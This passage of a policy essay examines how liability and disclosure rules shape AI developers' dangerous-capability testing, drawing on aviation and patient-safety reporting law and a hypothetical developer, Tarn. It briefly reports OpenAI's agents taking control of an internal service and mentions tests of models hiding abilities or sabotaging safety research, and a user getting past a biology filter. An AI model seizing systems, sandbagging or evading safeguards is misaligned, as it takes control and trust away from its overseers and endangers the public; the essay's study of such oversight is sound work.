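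The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which had examined the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. According to Chan, the researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

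Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule against people who thought they were doing their jobs. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what information the three shared. Neither side has said that the dispute was about recording or dating a dangerous capability. The researchers fear a discouraging effect, but nobody has measured one. OpenAI's November arrangement with METR and other outside testers shows that the dismissals did not end outside access.

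Even so, an engineer who sees a worrying result may now be more hesitant to tell an outsider. The test has already run, so her hesitation affects how quickly the news travels. If she tells nobody, the log date and sighting date stay the same, but the committee may reach its decision later. News about the agents' message board at OpenAI spread slowly, which suggests that such delays matter.

### Why developers test anyway

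In the worked example, a developer that gains more than $3 million from testing runs the test even under the weakest liability rule. For many tests of frontier models, the gain is probably much larger. Developers sell models that write and repair software, and finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicised GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in cybersecurity. A company that stopped measuring these skills would find it harder to improve its models or to persuade customers to choose them.

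Developers also test to protect themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service before they attacked anyone else. A company that doesn't know what its model can do cannot design an environment strong enough to contain it. A dangerous capability may also become public after release, when a fix costs more and the company's reputation is at stake. Polinsky and Shavell's model allows for firms having their own suspicions about their products, in which case buyers treat a decision not to test as a bad sign. An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing biology results would raise similar suspicion.

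Many of the people who run these tests do so to prevent a disaster. This motive is missing from the economic models, in which companies care only about money. How much it matters will depend on who controls the testing budget when a release is late.

These reasons don't apply equally to every test. A test of whether a model can hide its abilities from its developer, or sabotage safety research, has less direct commercial value than a coding benchmark. Biology tests are in between, because drug companies will pay for a model with laboratory skills but not for a measurement of how much it would help someone build a weapon. If a discovery record made test results legally dangerous, developers would probably first cut the tests with the least commercial value, which include some of the most important for safety.

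Developers could also run the same tests less thoroughly. Tarn's sales staff learned very little from the third round of tests on Tarn 5, the invented model, but that round greatly strengthened the evidence a court could later use. Tarn could have skipped it and still truthfully said that it had tested the model twice. Few outsiders would notice if a developer ended a long cyber test after 5 million tokens instead of 50 million.

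Researchers would struggle to show that a new law had discouraged testing. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of testing to avoid rushed work, not because of a disclosure duty. Developers change their methods with almost every model, and they already stop tests early to save time and money. To detect the law's effect, researchers would need to know how much effort each developer put into each kind of test beforehand, and most of that information is in the developers' own logs.

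## Rules that protect testing while keeping the record

Lawmakers who want both thorough tests and honest records could require tests, collect reports on a fixed schedule, limit how anyone may use those reports, punish missing records more than bad findings, or seal the records until someone suffers serious harm. Aviation and medicine have used some of these rules for decades. Most of the options have drawbacks for regulators or injured people.

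### Required tests

If the law requires a test, a developer that skips it has broken the law and can't plead ignorance. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, President Biden's 2023 executive order never required companies to run particular evaluations or to report that particular capabilities had emerged. California requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. The EU's stricter AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

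A useful rule would also specify how much elicitation a test needs. Weak elicitation delayed the decision of Tarn, the invented developer, on its model Tarn 5 by five weeks. A test due only at release can also come weeks too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely inside the company.

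American pesticide law, like drug law, requires a company to submit safety data before it can sell a new product. The Environmental Protection Agency can demand more than 100 studies for a new pesticide. By contrast, the agency had very little data on most industrial chemicals, for which the law seldom required tests.

But a fixed list of AI tests would soon go out of date, and developers might run only the tests on it. Passing those tests could also protect developers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device blocked his claims under state law. A testing law could prevent this by stating that passing a test does not limit anyone's right to sue.

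### Reports on a fixed schedule

Under a fixed schedule, a developer must file a report every quarter, whatever it has found. A bad result changes what the report contains, but not whether the developer has to file one.

METR tried a version of this in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed each company as a whole, using a plan it could repeat periodically. It did not tie the work to any model's release, which avoids adding work in the weeks before a launch, when staff are already rushing. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments by outsiders.

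Any company in the pilot could redact private information and could withdraw without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it resisted. A legal duty would at least have to stop companies from withdrawing secretly.

Charnock and colleagues think a fixed reporting schedule is easier to enforce than a requirement to report significant changes, which depends on developers monitoring themselves. However, they think reports made after a significant change can be more informative. They also cite METR's concern that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. They propose a report every 90 days or whenever the company's internal use changes significantly, whichever is sooner. That would bring back disputes about dates, since someone has to decide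 when a change became significant.

The main drawback of reporting only on a schedule, as with California's quarterly summaries, is delay. If a finding is equally likely to arise on any day of a 90-day cycle, it goes unreported for 45 days on average, and an injured person could not show that the developer missed a deadline. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring an urgent report when a score passes a level fixed before the test.

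Confidential reports on a schedule also reveal less to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that speeds up its research if it thinks the developer is far enough ahead. Advanced developers lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they publish less often. Suppose 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced developers, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to have come from one. With one plausible choice of the other numbers, advanced developers publish 10% of their findings, other developers publish 15%, and the rival speeds up after 50% of warnings. If the reward for publishing rises by half, those figures rise to 15%, 22.5% and 75%. A law that forced developers to publish every finding would be worse in this example, because the rival would speed up after every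 warning.

Ding finds that adding a confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. Ding's model doesn't cover scheduled reports, but the arrival of a report due every quarter should reveal even less.

### What Moran's bill would protect

A use limit bars anyone from using a report against the company that made it, or allows this only for stated purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reviewed systems for reporting harm and suggested that they may work better with safe harbours or other incentives to report. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives contains a broad use limit.

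Under the bill, nobody could use a developer's report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer, or demand it in litigation discovery. The same protection would cover drafts and messages the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use the information in a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. But agencies could still act on a report to prevent or reduce a danger, the government could enforce the duty to report, and anyone could be liable for the underlying events if the proof came from another source.

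| Use of a report about Tarn's model | Would the bill allow it? |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department fines Tarn for reporting late | Yes |
| A federal agency warns hospitals about the danger | Yes |
| A state uses information from the report to sue Tarn for misleading consumers | No |
| An injured person shows the report to a jury in a case against Tarn | No |
| An injured person shows the jury Tarn's original test log | Yes, if she obtained it independently |

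The bill leaves unclear what "independently" covers. If a leaked report tells a lawyer which log to ask for, Tarn could argue that the log is tainted. The bar on evidence also seems to apply to both sides, so Tarn could not show the jury its own timely, candid report, even if that was its best defence.

A discovery record that Tarn kept in the ordinary course of business would probably not be protected. The test software writes a log so that engineers can see how the model did, and an engineer messages her team lead to get the result checked. Neither the log nor the message is made solely to prepare a report. If another law required the record, Tarn would also be keeping it to comply with that law. The 2022 law on cyber incidents uses almost the same words, and its U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* explicitly adds that nothing in the law affects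 litigation discovery of records made for other purposes. Moran's bill has no such sentence, but a judge would probably reach the same result.

The use limit would therefore encourage testing less than it first appears to. The bill wouldn't reduce a lawyer's fear of how a test log could be used in court. It also creates an incentive to put frank analysis in the protected report and little in the ordinary record. Since the bill sets no period for keeping records, the protected report might eventually be the only full account.

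### Aviation's limited immunity

The best-known limit on how records can be used protects individuals. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its pilots misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and told its company, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system, but few people in aviation trusted an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

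Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names and returns a date-stamped slip that senders can use to prove when they reported. The FAA promised not to seek identifying information, and wrote in 2011 that the reports had stayed confidential for more than 34 years.

The immunity is narrow. According to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, and waives only the penalty. NASA says the violation must have been inadvertent and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA also passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* adds that the report must be filed within ten days of the violation, or of when the person knew or should have known about it. So even a scheme that people regard as forgiving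 can count its deadline from constructive knowledge.

An AI version could protect the engineer who reports a worrying result without protecting her employer. Injured people would lose little, and messages like those that never reached OpenAI's decision makers in the summer of 2026 would be more likely to get through. However, companies would have the same reasons as before to cancel a test. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern AI systems in use, goes further and recommends separating reporting from liability and using independent investigators. It warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

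Nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying became far safer after 1976, but engines, navigation and training also improved, and voluntary reports don't show how often a problem occurs.

### Patient safety records in court

American hospitals have much stronger legal protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organisation, which compares them with those of other hospitals. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over this "patient safety work product". The protection doesn't cover medical records or anything that a hospital keeps separately from its patient safety system. Hospitals and injured patients have fought for years over incident reports that seem to fit both the protected and the excluded categories.

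In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery sought an incident report that a nurse had entered in the hospital's patient safety system. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules already required hospitals to record. Two years later it softened this ruling, holding that a hospital that had met its state reporting duties could keep the rest of its system private, but that a judge could inspect the files of one that hadn't. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for patients in 2017, relying on a state constitutional right to see records of medical errors. In 2018, an Illinois appeals court sided with a hospital because the hospital's staff had prepared the reports only for a patient safety organisation.

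Discovery records would lead to almost the same dispute. If one law required Tarn to record a finding and another protected what Tarn sent to a confidential body, its lawyers would send every finding to that body. Kentucky and Florida judges would probably still treat the required record as open. A legislature could settle the matter by dividing the record. Courts would be able to see the model version, the test, the score, and who saw it and when, but the discussion of causes and remedies would stay private. Federal law treats air crashes in much the same way. In a damages case, lawyers can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

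There is only modest evidence on how well these protections work. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. About 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, but this was their own assessment. An earlier study by the same office, using cases from 2008, found that staff had entered only about 14% of patient harm in their hospitals' incident systems, often because they hadn't recognised the event as something to report. Legal protection can't fix that problem.

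### A privilege that most courts refuse

Companies have also asked judges to protect their internal reviews where no statute does. This protection, called the self-critical analysis privilege, goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let a malpractice plaintiff see the minutes of staff meetings about patient care. He thought doctors would stop criticising one another if lawyers could read what they said.

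Most later courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them because it doubted that disclosure would end routine safety reviews. Companies have strong reasons to hold these reviews anyway, including the wish to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. The Supreme Court had been similarly cautious in 1990, when it refused to create a privilege for universities' confidential assessments of professors and left the matter to Congress.

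Lower courts have disagreed about whether to protect aviation safety reports. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge protected reports that pilots made under the airline's voluntary safety programme. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another judge refused to protect similar reports, partly because Congress had considered the subject without creating a privilege.

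The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies well to AI tests that help sell a product, but less well to safety tests with little commercial value. Even so, a developer can't sensibly decide whether to run a test based on the chance that a judge will later accept the privilege, so protection has to be in a statute to change developers' behaviour.

### Heavier penalties for a missing record

Another approach leaves findings unprotected but makes hiding them more expensive than reporting them. If reporting a finding costs Tarn $4 million in delays and extra checks, and investigators would discover a hidden finding one time in five, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $20 million. Moran's bill allows penalties of up to $2 million a day, which would pass $20 million on the eleventh day. But the bill doesn't require testing, so a developer that never tested would owe nothing.

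Denmark applied this idea to aviation in 2001. Its law punishes pilots and air traffic controllers who fail to report certain incidents, but protects them from punishment for what they report if they do so within 72 hours and the case involves no accident, sabotage or abuse of alcohol or drugs. The law also bars officials from leaking the reports. The air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. This is the clearest evidence that this combination of rules gets people to report. It doesn't show how many collisions the reports prevented, or how a company with billions of dollars at stake would respond to similar rules.

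Under the 2022 cyber law, a company that reports an incident gets the limit on how its report can be used. A company that stays silent loses that protection, and the cybersecurity agency CISA can subpoena the facts and pass them to prosecutors and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Those that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would instead require a secretive developer to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm.

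The rules risk punishing a company with a gap in its log more severely than one that recorded a danger perfectly and released the model anyway. Leniency should cover finding the danger, not what the company did afterwards. The rules should also treat gaps left by honest mistakes more lightly than deletions, or staff will spend their time filling in forms.

### Sealed records

A developer could also deposit each record with an independent custodian, using the tamper-evident methods described earlier, and a court could open it only after a death, serious injury or comparable disaster. Most records would never be opened. A developer that tested thoroughly and caused no harm would not have its results brought into an unrelated lawsuit.

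Airliners already keep a similar record with a cockpit voice recorder, which runs throughout every flight. Normally nobody listens to the recording. After a crash, a judge may give it to a party in a lawsuit only after reviewing it privately and finding that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The recording is useful only if someone preserves it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the recording was lost because nobody stopped the device before it taped over the previous two hours.

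The main drawback of a sealed record is that regulators would learn what Tarn knew only after the harm that the knowledge might have prevented. Records of near misses would stay sealed. A deposit therefore works only if the developer also reports to a regulator, and the law must define serious harm clearly enough that a developer can't spend two years contesting whether to open the file.

### Hidden misconduct and unread reports

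Injured people have good reason to distrust this secrecy. In 2004 about 81% of Florida's voters approved the constitutional right to see records of medical errors, over the objections of hospitals and doctors. A shield that keeps out every record of a finding would protect a developer that ignored a known danger as much as one that fixed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that if outside evaluators' findings stay private, nobody else can judge their work, and developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems.

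Defenders of limited immunity reply that the protection takes nothing from a victim, because without it the company would not have written the report. This argument is fair for a voluntary analysis but not for a test log that would have existed anyway. That is another reason to protect analysis but not dated facts.

The University of Michigan's health system instead began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but openness clearly didn't cause a surge in lawsuits.

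Reports may also go unread. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that safety data had shown repeated close encounters near the airport, but the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports testimony that several systems had recorded thousands of such encounters. Officials mostly reviewed them one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, adds that the FAA had failed to see its own compliance checks at the tower as signs of a wider problem.

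The FAA had the data but lacked a process for seeing the pattern, so confidentiality does not explain this failure. The NTSB did not single out NASA's system. It recommended a public database of close encounters so that people outside the FAA could look for patterns. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to review each report by a deadline and publish the number of findings by type, with the developers' names removed. But there are so few frontier developers that outsiders would often guess which company a finding came from.

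### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose Tarn tests a new model on 4 May 2027. Twelve volunteers with basic training use it to plan how they would work with a dangerous virus, and experts judge nine of the plans workable. Twelve others have only a search engine, and the experts judge three of their plans workable. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Tarn's lead biologist reads the result the same day. On 1 June Tarn releases the model with a filter to block such requests. In September a man gets past the filter, and a cleaner at his workplace falls seriously ill.

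Under an open-record rule, Tarn must report within 15 days of an employee seeing the evidence. Courts can use everything, but no law requires the test. A broad shield sets the same deadline and also leaves the test optional, but the report and every internal record of the finding can't be used in court or enforcement. This shield covers more than Moran's bill does.

The third design, a sealed record, combines several remedies. The law requires the test before wide internal use. Tarn reports every quarter, or within seven days if eight or more volunteers succeed. These reports have the protection in Moran's bill. On the day of the test, Tarn also deposits a dated factual record, which a judge may open after a serious injury. Hiding or altering that record carries a heavier penalty than any finding would.

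| | Open record | Broad shield | Sealed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Risks creating evidence against itself, so it may skip the test | Can test with little legal risk | Must test, and answers in court for what it did with the result |
| The regulator | Hears by 19 May if Tarn tests, and can penalise a reckless release | Hears by 19 May if Tarn tests, but can't use the finding against Tarn | Hears by 11 May and can act to prevent harm, but needs other evidence to penalise the release |
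| The cleaner | Gets the report and the record if Tarn tested; otherwise must prove that it should have | Gets neither, and must find her own proof | Gets the score and the date Tarn's biologist saw it, but not Tarn's report |

If Tarn had strengthened the filter in May, the sealed record would also help Tarn by showing what it knew at the time. The design depends heavily on the level set in advance. If seven volunteers had succeeded, the regulator would have heard on 30 June, 29 days after the release. Someone in government would also need enough expertise to choose the test and keep it current.

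If Tarn would have run the test anyway, the open record is better for the cleaner, who gets everything, and it delays the regulator by only eight days. The case for the more complicated design therefore depends on how many tests open records would prevent, which is still unknown.
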